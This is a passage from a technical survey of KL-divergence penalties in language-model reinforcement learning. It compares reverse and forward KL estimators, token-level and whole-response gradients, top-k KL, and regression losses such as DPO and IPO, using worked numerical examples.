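The reverse-KL and forward-KL optima agree to first order when rewards vary little compared with β, since exp(x) and 1/(1 − x) are both about 1 + x for small x. In the running example with β = 0.72, the optimum is (0.8, 0.2) under the reverse KL and (0.756, 0.244) under the forward KL. The difference grows as the penalty weakens. With β = 0.1, response B keeps a probability of 0.005% under the reverse KL and 4.8% under the forward KL, about a thousand times as much. An inferior response's probability falls exponentially with its reward gap under the reverse KL, but only in inverse proportion to the gap under the forward KL.

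Vojnovic and Yun apply this to GRPO on a question with one right and one wrong answer. With groups of two responses, the normalised rewards are 1 and −1 whenever the answers differ. They take β = 0.04, then the default in the training library TRL. If the reference policy is right 1% of the time, training with k3 as loss settles at a policy that is right 96% of the time. With a true reverse-KL penalty, the wrong answer's share would be about one in 700 million instead of 4%. At this β, the right answer dominates under either penalty, but k3 as loss keeps the wrong answer far more likely.

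A developer might well prefer that outcome, but it does not follow from the developer's stated objective, and a β chosen for one penalty has a different effect under the other. The difference also persists with more data. In a problem with 100 possible responses, Tang and Munos found that taking more samples per update brought k1 in reward closer to the stated optimum, while k3 as loss stopped at a fixed distance from that optimum and approached the forward-KL optimum instead.

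These formulas treat a response as a single choice. In practice, GRPO computes k3 token by token, which changes the gradient again.

### What a token-by-token loss leaves out

Write s_t for the log-ratio of token t given its prefix, and g_t for the gradient of that token's log-probability. Both add up over the tokens of a response, so the whole-response gradient is

∇KL(π‖π_ref) = E[(Σ_t s_t)(Σ_t g_t)].

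Multiplying out the brackets pairs every log-ratio with every token's score. The pairs in which the log-ratio comes from an earlier token average to zero, because g_t has mean zero once the prefix is given and a later choice cannot change an earlier log-ratio. The remaining pairs fall into two groups:

∇KL(π‖π_ref) = E[Σ_t s_t g_t] + E[Σ_t g_t Σ_{u>t} s_u].

The sum of s_t g_t is the *per-token part*, which adds up the gradients of the next-token KLs with the prefixes held fixed. The other sum is the *future part*, which accounts for how each token affects the divergence after it. A token on which the two models agree can still lead to a passage on which they disagree strongly.

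k2 as loss includes the future part only if the terms are summed before squaring. For the whole response, k2 is ½(Σ_t s_t)², whose gradient (Σ_t s_t)(Σ_t g_t) contains both parts. If the code instead sums ½s_t² over tokens, the gradient is Σ_t s_t g_t, which omits the future part. The proof by Liu and colleagues that k2 as loss equals k1 in reward treats the response as one action, so it does not cover a k2 loss computed token by token.

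The future part can reverse the direction of the update. Consider again the policy that starts with a or b with equal probability, while the reference policy gives them probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4. After a, the policy always continues with a token to which the reference gives a probability of 1/3, and after b the models agree. For the logit of a, the per-token part is

0.25 × (log(2/3) − log 2) = −0.275.

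A token-by-token penalty therefore raises the probability of a until it reaches 3/4. The future part of the gradient is 0.25 × (log 3 − 0) = 0.275, which cancels the per-token part exactly. The whole-response gradient is zero because both responses are twice as likely under the policy as under the reference. If the continuations stay the same, the token-by-token penalty increases the whole-response KL from 0.693 to 0.824 by moving a to 3/4.

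PPO-style training with k1 in reward normally keeps the future part, because the algorithm credits each token with its own penalty and all later ones. An implementation that credited each token only with its own penalty would lose the future part, even with k1 in reward.

k3 computed token by token is further from the stated objective. Its average gradient adds up next-token forward-KL gradients, but over prefixes that the policy produces. The forward KL of whole responses would need prefixes from the reference policy. Tang and Munos conclude that the result is not even a partial gradient of any existing whole-response divergence. Shah and colleagues add a general warning about updates that are not the gradient of any function. A true gradient always points uphill on some fixed surface, so small steps along it make progress on that surface. Without such a surface, nothing guarantees that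 training stays near a good solution once it has found one. The warning concerns a missing guarantee and does not predict failure, and k3 as loss trained stably in their own experiments.

### Reducing the variance without adding bias

The main drawback of the whole-response gradient is noise. In (Σ_t s_t)(Σ_t g_t), the log-ratio of the entire response multiplies the score of every token, including tokens that had no influence on most of that log-ratio. Tang and Munos give two ways to reduce the noise without changing the gradient's average.

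The *leave-one-out* form uses the same kind of baseline as for the reward, but subtracts it from the total log-ratio S_i of each of n responses to a prompt:

(1/n) Σ_i (S_i − (1/(n − 1)) Σ_{j≠i} S_j) ∇log π(y_i),

The baseline approximates the KL itself, a choice Tang and Munos describe as near-optimal. It doesn't always help with very short responses. In the two-response example, subtracting the exact KL raises the standard deviation of the gradient from 0.26 to 0.33.

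The *cumulative* form drops the pairs that average to zero, leaving each token's score multiplied by its own log-ratio and the later ones:

Σ_t g_t Σ_{u≥t} s_u.

This removes almost half of the terms.

Amini and colleagues extend their Rao-Blackwellised estimator to the gradient. Let K_t be the exact KL between the two next-token distributions at position t. Their gradient estimate is

Σ_t [∇K_t + K_t ∇log π(y_{<t})],

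where y_{<t} is the part of the response before token t. The term ∇K_t gives the per-token part without sampling the next token. The other term gives the future part, because it multiplies the divergence at each position by the score of the tokens that led there. Differentiating Σ_t K_t automatically would produce only the first term, so exact next-token KLs do not by themselves solve the problem. As with the KL's value, the averaging does not guarantee a lower variance for the whole sum.

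We can see how these methods scale with length in a response made of independent choices, each like the one in the running example and with its own logit. The table gives the variance of a single-response gradient estimate, summed over all the logits.

| Gradient estimate | 10 choices | 100 choices |
|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 6.3 | 5,929 |
| Whole response, exact KL as baseline | 5.5 | 498 |
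| Cumulative | 2.8 | 2,007 |
| Rao-Blackwellised | 1.7 | 1,952 |
| k2 token by token | 0.65 | 6.5 |

Dropping the irrelevant pairs helps more than the baseline for ten choices, but the baseline helps more for a hundred, because most of the noise then comes from the average size of the remaining log-ratios. Rao-Blackwellisation does not remove that noise either. The best unbiased method would subtract the expected remaining KL separately at each token. For a hundred choices, this would reduce the variance to 255 with the cumulative form and, in this example, to zero with the Rao-Blackwellised form. Tang and Munos consider a useful token-level baseline difficult to compute. PPO's value function is trained to provide a similar baseline when the reward includes the KL penalty.

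The token-by-token row shows the difficulty with this view. The choices in the example are independent, so no token affects later divergence and the future part averages to zero. Estimating it still accounts for nearly all the variance of the cumulative form. In real text the future part is rarely zero, but with thousands of tokens its estimate may be too noisy to be useful. Zhang and Ba accept that the whole-response gradient is correct for the stated objective but still recommend the token-level penalty for training on long reasoning.

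## The case for token-level penalties with lower variance

Zhang and Ba object that the whole-response gradient weights each token by too much of the divergence that comes after it. This gradient multiplies a token's score by the sum of its own log-ratio and all later ones, while a token-level penalty uses only the token's own log-ratio. In a reasoning response of several thousand tokens, the multiplier for an early token is almost entirely a sum of later log-ratios, and the token did little to cause most of them. Zhang and Ba conclude that the whole-response penalty does not help when responses are long and rewards are reliable.

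The multiplier also grows with the length of the response, which *Trust Region Policy Distillation* (2026) describes as a length bias. If the log-ratios average 0.01 per token, the penalty on the first token is about 10β in a 1,000-token response and β in a 100-token response, so the policy can reduce its penalty by writing less. This incentive follows from the stated objective, because a longer response has more places to diverge, but a developer who wants the model to reason at length may not want it.

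### Bias against variance

*A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes the token-level update as unbiased for the KL between next-token distributions at a fixed prefix, but generally biased for the KL between distributions over whole responses.

Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation*, worked out how much the omission reduces variance. In *on-policy distillation*, a student model writes responses and learns to match a teacher's next-token probabilities on them. This amounts to a reverse KL penalty with the teacher as the reference policy and no reward. For a response of T tokens, the whole-response gradient contains up to T² products of a log-ratio and a score, while the token-level gradient contains T. If each product is bounded, the variance can grow as fast as T⁴ for the whole-response gradient and T² for the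 token-level one, though it typically grows more slowly. In the earlier example of independent choices, going from 10 to 100 choices multiplied the variance by about 940 for the whole-response gradient and by 10 for the token-level one.

Fu and colleagues also describe a compromise, which multiplies a log-ratio u tokens later by γᵘ, with γ between 0 and 1. Setting γ = 0 gives the token-level update, and γ = 1 gives the cumulative form of the whole-response gradient. The table shows the effect of γ in two examples from the last section, the 100 independent choices and the policy that starts with a or b, where the whole-response gradient is zero.

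| γ | Variance, 100 independent choices | Average gradient, a-or-b example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.5 | −0.275 |
| 0.9 | 36 | −0.027 |
| 1 | 2,007 | 0 |

Setting γ = 0.9 removes nearly all of the bias and introduces only a small part of the variance, but this is because the relevant divergence comes just one token later. A divergence 100 tokens later would have a weight of 0.00003. In a simulated task, Fu and colleagues found that a higher γ generally increased gradient variance, and that at γ = 1 the policy drifted instead of moving consistently towards its target.

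Zhang and Ba's evidence comes from training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to answer questions with a search engine. Their reference policy is a slow moving average of the trained policy's parameters. With a token-level penalty, this setup reached an average accuracy of 34.8% over seven datasets, compared with 31.2% for ordinary GRPO. WARP, an earlier method with a moving reference and a whole-response penalty, reached 10.6%. The gap between WARP and Zhang and Ba's method cannot be credited to the penalty alone, because WARP also averages the weights of separately trained policies.

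### Sampled estimates with the right value and gradient

A token-level penalty still needs an estimate of each next-token KL. As a loss, k1 and k3 have the right value but the wrong gradient, and k2 has the right gradient but the wrong value. Zhang and Ba repair this token by token, with the ratio from the last section,

ρ = π(v)/stop-gradient(π(v)),

where v is the sampled token. The ratio equals one, and its derivative is the score function. With r = π_ref(v)/π(v) as before, they define three estimates:

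- K3++ = ρ (r − 1 − log r)
- K4 = ρ × stop-gradient(−log r)
- K5 = stop-gradient(r) × log r + log ρ

K3++ and K4 estimate the reverse KL, and K5 estimates the forward KL. In the gradient of K3++, ρ contributes (r − 1 − log r) times the score and k3 contributes (1 − r) times the score. The r − 1 and 1 − r cancel, leaving −log r times the score, which is the correct reverse-KL gradient. In K4, the stop-gradient means that only ρ is differentiated, and the result is the same.

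In the table, A and B from the running example are the two candidates for the next token, with π = (0.8, 0.2) and π_ref = (0.5, 0.5). The reverse KL is 0.193 and its gradient is 0.222. The forward KL is 0.223 and its gradient is 0.300.

| Estimate | Value for A | Value for B | Mean value | Gradient for A | Gradient for B | Mean gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K3++ | 0.095 | 0.584 | 0.193 | 0.094 | 0.733 | 0.222 |
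| K4 | 0.470 | −0.916 | 0.193 | 0.094 | 0.733 | 0.222 |
| K5 | −0.294 | 2.291 | 0.223 | 0.075 | 1.200 | 0.300 |

K3++, K4 and k2 as loss have identical gradients on every sample, so the choice between them affects only the KL value in the training log, which is usually steadier with K3++. K5 and k3 as loss also have identical gradients. Replacing k3 with K5 would therefore not change the training, but the log would show the forward KL that k3 as loss already penalises.

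These estimates remove a mismatch between value and gradient, but they do not make the gradient less noisy. Reducing the noise requires information about more than one token.

### Top-k KL

Computing the next-token KL exactly removes the noise from sampling the token, but it requires the probabilities of the entire vocabulary, which in current models is typically 130,000 to 260,000 tokens. Most of the probability usually sits on a few of them. Zhang and Ba therefore compute those few exactly and sample the rest. For the reverse KL at one prefix, the method has three steps:

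1. Take the k most likely tokens under the sampling policy (the *head*) and add up π(v) log(π(v)/π_ref(v)) over them.
2. Draw one token from the remainder of the vocabulary (the *tail*), in proportion to its probability. Evaluate K4 on it and multiply by the tail's total probability. This token serves only the penalty, and the response does not continue from it.
3. Subtract Δ = Σ [π(v) − stop-gradient(π(v))], where the sum runs over the head.

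The value of Δ is zero, but its gradient is the gradient of the head's total probability. With k = 1 in the running example, A is the head and B is the tail:

| Part | Value | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Exact sum over the head | 0.376 | 0.235 |
| Weighted tail sample | −0.183 | 0.147 |
| −Δ | 0 | −0.160 |
| Total | 0.193 | 0.222 |

Without Δ, the value would still be correct, but the gradient would be 0.382. The derivative of π log(π/π_ref) is (log(π/π_ref) + 1) times the derivative of π. Over the whole vocabulary, the +1 terms cancel because probabilities sum to one. K4 leaves out the +1 terms for tokens outside the head, so those for tokens in the head don't cancel.

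The leftover term pushes probability from the head into the tail, because training then minimises the KL plus the head's total probability. Suppose the reference policy puts 0.8 on the head and 0.2 on the tail, and the policy already matches it. The correct penalty would leave the policy unchanged, while the version without Δ would move it to about (0.60, 0.40). In general, omitting Δ divides the odds of each head token against a tail token by e. For the forward KL, the head comes from the reference policy and the tail estimate uses K5. The bias then has the opposite sign, so adding Δ corrects it.

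With Δ included, the estimate and its gradient are unbiased for any k. Zhang and Ba also prove that the estimate's variance is never higher than that of sampling one token from the same distribution. Setting k = 0 gives the ordinary sampled estimate, and setting k to the vocabulary size gives the exact KL. Memory grows linearly with k. For a response of 1,000 tokens, a vocabulary of 130,000 and 32-bit numbers, the log-probabilities take up about 4 kilobytes per model at k = 0, 130 kilobytes at k = 32, 1 megabyte at k = 256 and 520 megabytes for the full vocabulary. Storing which tokens are in the head roughly doubles the figures for k = 32 and k = 256.

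### Leaving out the tail

A simpler method keeps the head and drops the tail sample. This biases the estimate, and the harm depends on how the head is treated.

If the code only sums π(v) log(π(v)/π_ref(v)) over a fixed head, each term is smallest when π(v) is 1/e, or about 37%, of π_ref(v). The policy can therefore lower the penalty by moving most of its probability into the tail. This probably explains why Fu and colleagues saw training collapse rapidly when they used such a sum over the teacher's most likely tokens. Subtracting Δ moves the minimum to π(v) = π_ref(v) for every head token. The tail's total probability then also matches the reference, but the penalty doesn't constrain how that probability is divided among the tail tokens.

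Fu and colleagues instead rescaled both models' head probabilities to sum to one. Huang and Wei (2026), in *Tail-Aware Top-k On-Policy Distillation*, show that this also fails to constrain the tail. The rescaled loss can be zero while the student puts 60% of its probability outside the head, and the loss's gradient never acts on the tail tokens. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to match OpenThinker3-7B with k = 16, the student's tail probability rose to about 0.6.

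Their remedy is to treat the tail as one extra token. The resulting KL equals the full next-token KL minus

(tail probability) × KL(policy within the tail‖reference within the tail),

so it is never too high, and it is close to exact when the tail is small. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* uses the same partition, and notes that a head containing only the sampled token reduces it to a two-way comparison between that token and everything else. In Huang and Wei's experiments, the extra token kept the tail probability near zero. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 38.7%, against 33.4% with rescaling and 37.2% with a single sampled token.

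Fu and colleagues had found that rescaling worked better than a single sampled token with the same student and teacher. The difference may come from how the student wrote its responses. Fu and colleagues used top-p sampling, which stops the student from generating its least likely tokens. With top-p sampling, rescaling scored 23.6% on a mathematics competition (AIME 2024) and the single sampled token scored 21.6%. When they turned it off, the scores fell to 17.7% and 20.4%.

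### When the tail sample is worth its noise

Sampling the tail removes the bias but adds variance. Zhang and Ba measured this trade-off on simulated next-token distributions with a vocabulary of 32,000. They scaled the policy's random scores so that its 32 most likely tokens had between 20% and 90% of the probability, and varied k from 4 to 256 and the number of samples from 1 to 32,768. They compared each estimated gradient with the exact one.

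Top-k KL had a lower error than a single-token estimate throughout. The truncated sum, with Δ but no tail sample, did better still when there were few samples. Its error is pure bias and stays constant, while the error of top-k KL falls as samples accumulate. The two meet at a critical sample size:

critical sample size = (variance of one tail sample)/(bias from dropping the tail)².

Zhang and Ba recommend including the tail when k is small and considering the truncated sum when k is large. The critical sizes do not carry over directly to training, because all the samples in the simulation came from the same pair of distributions, whereas almost every prefix in real text occurs once. The tail biases at different prefixes may partly cancel, which would make the tail sample less useful than the simulation suggests.

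The search-engine experiments used GRPO with β = 0.001 and the moving reference. The table gives average accuracy, with k = 32 for every top-k run.

| Token-level penalty | Direction of KL | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| k3 on the sampled token | Forward | 34.8% |
| Top-k, full estimate | Forward | 42.3% |
| Top-k, truncated | Forward | 42.2% |
| Top-k, full estimate | Reverse | 36.4% |
| Top-k, Δ added back | Reverse | 42.5% |
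| Top-k, Δ added back, high-variance tail | Reverse | 41.6% |

The tail made no visible difference to the forward-KL runs. Huang and Wei found a similar result in distillation. Correcting the remaining bias with the sampled token raised average mathematics accuracy from 53.6% to 54.4% for one pair of models and from 44.62% to 44.65% for another.

The high-variance tail term reuses the token that continues the response, so it is zero when that token is in the head. If the tail holds 1% of the probability, the term is zero at 99 prefixes out of 100 and very large at the other. Drawing a separate token from the tail reduces the term's mean square by a factor of 100. The 41.6% is best compared with the 42.5% above it, since both are reverse-KL runs, and a gap of 0.9 points is small for such a difference in noise.

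The gain from k3 to top-k forward KL is much larger, at 7.5 points. It looks like a benefit of lower variance, because both follow the same average gradient when sampling is on-policy. However, the top-k forward run also used half the learning rate, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of variance.

The reverse-KL rows are evidence against preferring unbiased gradients for their own sake. The unbiased estimate scored 36.4%. Δ removes a term that pushes probability into the tail, and adding that term back raised the score to 42.5%. Zhang and Ba treat the term as a deliberate entropy bonus.

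### Choosing the forward KL on purpose

Some researchers deliberately choose the forward KL, although Tang and Munos call the forward-KL gradient of k3 a bug. They want the policy to keep the variety of the reference policy, and they use the forward KL because it penalises a policy for abandoning anything the reference policy does often. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) compares this to rehearsing old material to avoid forgetting it. In its experiments on mathematics and code, a forward-KL objective produced several styles of solution, whereas a reverse-KL objective produced one. Accuracy also improved, both with one attempt per problem and with several.

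The difference is visible in the gradient for each token's score before normalisation (its logit). *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) derives both:

forward KL: π(v) − π_ref(v)

reverse KL: π(v) [log(π(v)/π_ref(v)) − KL(π‖π_ref)]

The factor π(v) makes the reverse-KL gradient approach zero for tokens that have very low probability under the policy. Suppose the policy's probability for token B has fallen to 0.001, while the reference policy's is 0.5. The gradient with respect to B's logit is then −0.499 for the forward KL and −0.007 for the reverse KL, so the forward KL pushes B's logit up about 70 times as strongly.

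With k3, this pull occurs only when the policy samples B, which is rare, and the resulting update is very large. Top-k forward KL sums over the reference policy's k most likely tokens, so it includes B every time. This makes a deliberate forward-KL penalty much more practical than it would seem from k3 alone.

The forward KL also changes which rewards matter. Zhang and Ba show that its optimum is the same as the reverse-KL optimum for a transformed reward,

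−β log(λ − r(y)) + constant,

where λ is the constant that makes the forward-KL optimum sum to one. The slope of this transformation is π(y)/π_ref(y) at the optimum. It stretches differences between responses that the policy favours and compresses differences between those it disfavours. In the running example with β = 0.1, the reward gap of 1 between A and B counts as a gap of only 0.30, which is why B keeps 4.8% of the probability.

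*Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) points out that covering everything can leave noticeable probability on poor or unlikely responses, and proposes a family of divergences between forward and reverse KL. Zhang and Ba's results also suggest that the benefit may come from entropy rather than from the forward KL itself. Their forward-KL runs kept a higher entropy than the plain reverse-KL runs for most of training, and the two directions scored about the same once the reverse KL had the extra entropy term.

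### What a token-level penalty optimises

Tang and Munos objected in 2025 that a token-level loss gives at best part of the gradient of the whole-response KL. That part need not be the gradient of any function. Suppose a response starts with a or b, θ₁ controls that choice, θ₂ controls the next token after a, and the policy and reference model agree after b. Let K(θ₂) be the next-token KL after a. The token-level update for θ₁ depends only on the first choice, so it does not change with θ₂. The update for θ₂ is π(a) K′(θ₂), which does change with θ₁. If both updates were partial derivatives of one function, these two rates of change would be equal, because mixed second derivatives do not depend on the order of differentiation. They are not equal, so no such function exists, and the warning from Shah and colleagues about updates without an underlying objective applies.

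This does not leave a token-level penalty without a destination. If the policy can set its probabilities separately at each prefix, the update comes to rest when

π(v | prefix) ∝ π_ref(v | prefix) exp(Q(v)/β),

where Q(v) is the expected reward after choosing v. The whole-response optimum has the same form, except that it first subtracts from Q(v) the expected cost of later divergence. *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (2026) finds a similar dependence when a student learns from several teachers at once: the best probability for a token depends on all the continuations that may follow it.

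A token-level penalty that ignores divergence at later tokens can reverse the policy's preference between two tokens. Suppose that the reference policy chooses *a* or *b* with equal probability, and that the reward after *b* is always 0.8. After *a*, the reward is 1 or 0 depending on the next token, which the reference policy also chooses with equal probability. With β = 0.5, the policy under either penalty chooses the better of these next tokens 88% of the time, so the expected reward after *a* is 0.88. Under the token-level penalty, the policy therefore chooses *a* with probability 0.54. The whole-response penalty also subtracts 0.16 from the value of *a* for the later divergence, which lowers that probability to 0.46. *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026) calls token-level objectives of this kind myopic.

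Tang and Munos also found that whole-response gradients reduced the KL faster than token-level gradients when they distilled a 70-billion-parameter model into an 8-billion-parameter one, so the extra variance is not always prohibitive. However, they measured the whole-response KL, which favours methods that target it, whereas Zhang and Ba measured task accuracy.

Zhang and Ba limit their recommendation to long responses with reliable rewards, and preference training often has neither. Its responses tend to be shorter, so a token-level penalty removes less variance. Its reward model is also less reliable on unfamiliar text. An early token that leads the policy into such text may have a small log-ratio itself, in which case the problem would appear only in the later log-ratios.

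## The case for replacing the sampled penalty with a regression loss

Whole-response and token-level penalties both estimate a KL divergence from samples during training. A third view holds that this is unnecessary, because the form of the optimal policy is already known. Taking logarithms of π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)/Z and rearranging gives

r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z.

At the optimum, the reward minus β times the log-ratio therefore equals β log Z for every response to a prompt. In the running example with β = 0.72, this difference is 3 − 0.72 × 0.470 = 2.66 for A and 2 + 0.72 × 0.916 = 2.66 for B.

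Training can then be a regression that fits the policy's log-ratios to the rewards or preferences. An ordinary language model computes the log-ratio of a given response exactly (diffusion language models have to estimate it). The loss contains no average over the policy's own responses, so it needs no KL estimator.

### Direct preference optimisation

The best-known loss of this kind is direct preference optimisation (DPO), from Rafailov and colleagues. It uses a fixed set of comparisons, each with a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l to the same prompt. It also assumes the *Bradley-Terry model*, in which the probability that people prefer y₁ to y₂ depends only on the difference in reward:

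P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)).

Write s(y) for the policy's log-ratio. Substituting the expression for the reward gives

r(y₁) − r(y₂) = β s(y₁) + β log Z − β s(y₂) − β log Z = β[s(y₁) − s(y₂)].

The constant cancels because both responses answer the same prompt. Rafailov and colleagues rely on this cancellation to avoid estimating Z. The DPO loss is the negative log-probability of the observed preference:

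−log σ(β[s(y_w) − s(y_l)]).

If A has reward 3 and B has reward 2, people prefer A in σ(1) = 73% of comparisons. Given enough comparisons, the loss reaches its minimum when β[s(A) − s(B)] = 1. For β = 0.72, this gives the policy (0.8, 0.2), which is also the optimum of the KL-regularised objective.

The gradient of the loss is

−β σ(β[s(y_l) − s(y_w)]) [∇log π(y_w) − ∇log π(y_l)].

Each update raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. The update's weight is β/2 when the policy equals the reference, and it shrinks as the policy fits the comparison. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate without this weight.

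### Identity preference optimisation

In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) objected that the Bradley-Terry model turns a certain preference into an infinite reward difference. If people always prefer A to B, DPO's optimum gives B zero probability however large β is. They proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO), in which the reward is a response's win rate g(y) against responses from a sampling distribution μ. A win rate lies between 0 and 1, so the KL penalty keeps its effect.

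At the optimum for this reward, s(y) − s(y′) = [g(y) − g(y′)]/β, and Z has cancelled again. The natural loss is the squared gap between the two sides, averaged over pairs from μ. The win rates are unknown, but Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that a single label I can replace their difference, where I is 1 if y wins and 0 if it loses. This changes the average loss only by a constant. Each comparison then supplies two terms, one for each order of the responses:

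½[(h − 1/β)² + h²] = (h − 1/(2β))² + constant, where h = s(y_w) − s(y_l).

Using both orders of each preference pair reduces the variance of the loss. The final IPO loss, (h − 1/(2β))², has a finite target for h. If people always prefer A to B and the reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5, IPO gives A a probability of 0.62 at β = 1 and 0.993 at β = 0.1.

Because its target is finite, IPO can also fit a comparison perfectly and still leave the rejected response more probable than the preferred one. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that this happens when the reference policy's log-probability for the rejected response exceeds that for the preferred one by more than 1/(2β). This follows from the KL-regularised objective itself, which limits how far the policy can move from the reference.

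*Generalized Preference Optimization* places DPO and IPO in one family of losses for fixed preference data. Expanding the DPO loss shows how close they are near the start of training. With x = β[s(y_w) − s(y_l)],

−log σ(x) = log 2 − x/2 + x²/8 − ….

The x² term pulls the two log-ratios together, as the square in IPO does. But for large x, the DPO loss behaves like exp(−x), which always decreases, so x can grow without bound when every label agrees.

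### The squared difference as a KL penalty

The squared difference of log-ratios is closely related to the gradient estimates for the reverse KL. Draw two responses from the current policy and let S₁ and S₂ be their log-ratios. Then

∇[¼(S₁ − S₂)²] = ½(S₁ − S₂)[∇log π(y₁) − ∇log π(y₂)].

The leave-one-out estimate that Tang and Munos recommend, with two responses, is

½[(S₁ − S₂)∇log π(y₁) + (S₂ − S₁)∇log π(y₂)],

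which is the same expression. A quarter of the squared difference is therefore a loss whose automatic derivative is an unbiased estimate of the reverse-KL gradient, with the baseline built in. For more than two responses, the equivalent loss is half the sample variance of their log-ratios.

We can check this with π = (0.8, 0.2). The two samples differ 32% of the time, and the derivative is then ½ × 1.386 × 1 = 0.693. Averaged over all pairs, the derivative is 0.222, which is the true KL gradient. The loss averages 0.154, while the KL is 0.193, so the loss, like k2, gives an unbiased gradient but a biased estimate of the KL.

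Adding the reward gives a complete training loss for a pair y and y′:

(1/(4β)) {r(y) − r(y′) − β[s(y) − s(y′)]}².

On-policy, the gradient of the regression loss equals the leave-one-out gradient of the KL-regularised objective, with the sign reversed because training minimises a loss. Its advantage over the earlier penalties is that when responses come from another distribution μ, π* is still the only policy with zero loss, as long as μ gives every response some probability. The loss is zero for every pair if π = π*. Conversely, if the loss is zero for every pair, r(y) − β s(y) is the same for all responses, so π(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β), which makes π equal to π*.

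Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove a corresponding uniqueness result for IPO, including that the loss has no other local minimum when the policy can set each response's probability freely. In *Contrastive Policy Gradient*, Flet-Berliac and colleagues (2024) generalise both IPO and the classic policy gradient into a method for training on scored responses. Tang and Munos state, without proof, that only a squared penalty preserves the optimum off-policy.

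A regression loss that squares the error on single responses, rather than on the difference between two, has the right optimum only if its baseline is β log Z. Suppose that the reference policy samples A and B equally often, their rewards are 3 and 2, and β = 0.72. The pairwise loss gives the correct π(A) = 0.8. Minimising (r(y) − 2.5 − β s(y))² on single responses, where s(y) is the log-ratio of the policy to the reference and 2.5 is the average reward, gives π(A) = 0.77 because β log Z is 2.66 here.

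The guarantee also assumes a fixed reward. IPO's reward is a win rate against μ, so changing μ can change which response is best. Suppose people prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 70% of the time and B to C 99% of the time. B has the highest win rate if μ mostly produces C, but A has the highest if μ mostly produces A and B in equal numbers. μ also determines which errors training reduces most if the network cannot fit all the log-ratios at once.

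Regression does not remove the noise that Zhang and Ba object to in long responses. With fresh pairs from the policy, the pairwise loss has the same gradient as the whole-response estimate, and hence the same variance. Using stored pairs avoids generating new responses but does not remove the noise either.

### Estimating log Z for a single response

Pairs are not always available. A dataset may contain one scored response per prompt, in which case the loss is

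(r(y) − β s(y) − β log Z)².

Here Z does not cancel. It is the average of exp(r(y)/β) over the reference policy's responses, so averaging over n sampled responses gives an unbiased estimate of Z. The logarithm of that estimate is biased downwards, because overestimating Z raises the logarithm by less than underestimating Z by the same amount lowers it.

Suppose that the reference policy's responses have rewards of 0 or 1 with equal probability, and that β = 0.5. Then

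β log Z = 0.5 × log[(1 + e²)/2] = 0.717.

With one sample, the estimate is 0.5 × log exp(r/0.5), which is just that sample's reward, so it averages 0.500. With four samples, the estimate depends on how many have a reward of 1:

| Samples with reward 1 | Probability | Estimate of β log Z |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/16 | 0 |
| 1 | 4/16 | 0.477 |
| 2 | 6/16 | 0.717 |
| 3 | 4/16 | 0.878 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 1 |

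The average is 0.670. To see how this affects training, suppose there are only two responses, the training responses come from the reference policy, and each estimate of Z uses separate samples. The optimal policy gives the better response a probability of 0.881. Training settles at 0.871 with four samples per estimate and at 0.833 with one. If the training responses came from the current policy instead, the error would act as a baseline and leave the average gradient unchanged.

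For large n, the bias is approximately

−β χ²(π*‖π_ref)/(2n),

where the chi-square divergence is now the variance of π*(y)/π_ref(y) over the reference policy's responses. The estimate is therefore worst when the optimal policy relies on responses that the reference policy rarely gives. If only 1% of responses have a reward of 1 and β = 0.1, the true value of β log Z is 0.540. Four samples contain no success 96% of the time, and the average estimate is 0.034.

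One way to reduce this bias is to draw many reference responses per prompt before training. The same estimate of Z can be used for the whole run, because Z depends on the reference policy and the reward but not on the current policy. Another way is to replace β log Z with the average reward. The two agree when β is large compared with the spread of rewards, but they differ at β = 0.5 in the first example, where the average reward is 0.500 however many samples are used.

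A third option changes the reward so that Z is known. Replace each reward by its *quantile*, the share of the reference policy's responses that score no higher. Without ties, quantiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so

Z = β(exp(1/β) − 1).

The quantile must still be estimated from samples, but the corresponding share of the samples is an unbiased estimate and enters the loss's gradient linearly, so estimating it adds no bias to the gradient. However, the objective is different, because it depends on a response's rank and not on how much better the response is. The formula also fails when many responses have the same reward, as happens when rewards are either 0 or 1.

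### Errors from limited data

The main objection to regression is that it replaces error in the KL estimate with error from gaps in the dataset. The proofs assume that the data cover every response, but a real dataset has only a few comparisons per prompt.

With few comparisons, noisy preferences can look certain. If people prefer response A to response B 80% of the time, three comparisons all favour A with probability 51%. DPO then pushes the probability of B towards zero, whatever β is. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested this with three possible responses and one comparison of each pair, with results consistent with a single ranking. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had put nearly all the probability on the top response for every β they tried, while IPO stayed close to the reference policy when β was large. They argue that ordinary RLHF suffers less because its separate reward model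 underfits and so never reaches the infinite reward differences that such data imply.

IPO does not solve the problem of responses that are missing from the data. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give an example with three responses and a uniform reference policy, where the data contain only the first two responses. The loss fixes the ratio between those two probabilities and leaves the third free. For instance, if people always prefer the first response and β = 1, the policies (0.62, 0.38, 0) and (0.062, 0.038, 0.90) both minimise the loss. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) similarly criticises DPO and IPO for controlling the ratio between two responses' probabilities but not how far each probability is from the reference policy.

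A sampled KL penalty would detect a policy drifting towards a response outside the stored pairs. If the policy gave that response 90% of the time, it would soon produce it in training, and the log-ratio would show that the response had become much more likely. A regression on the stored pairs never evaluates that response. Sampling new pairs from the policy would address this, but it requires new preferences or a reward model, as well as the generation that regression was meant to avoid.

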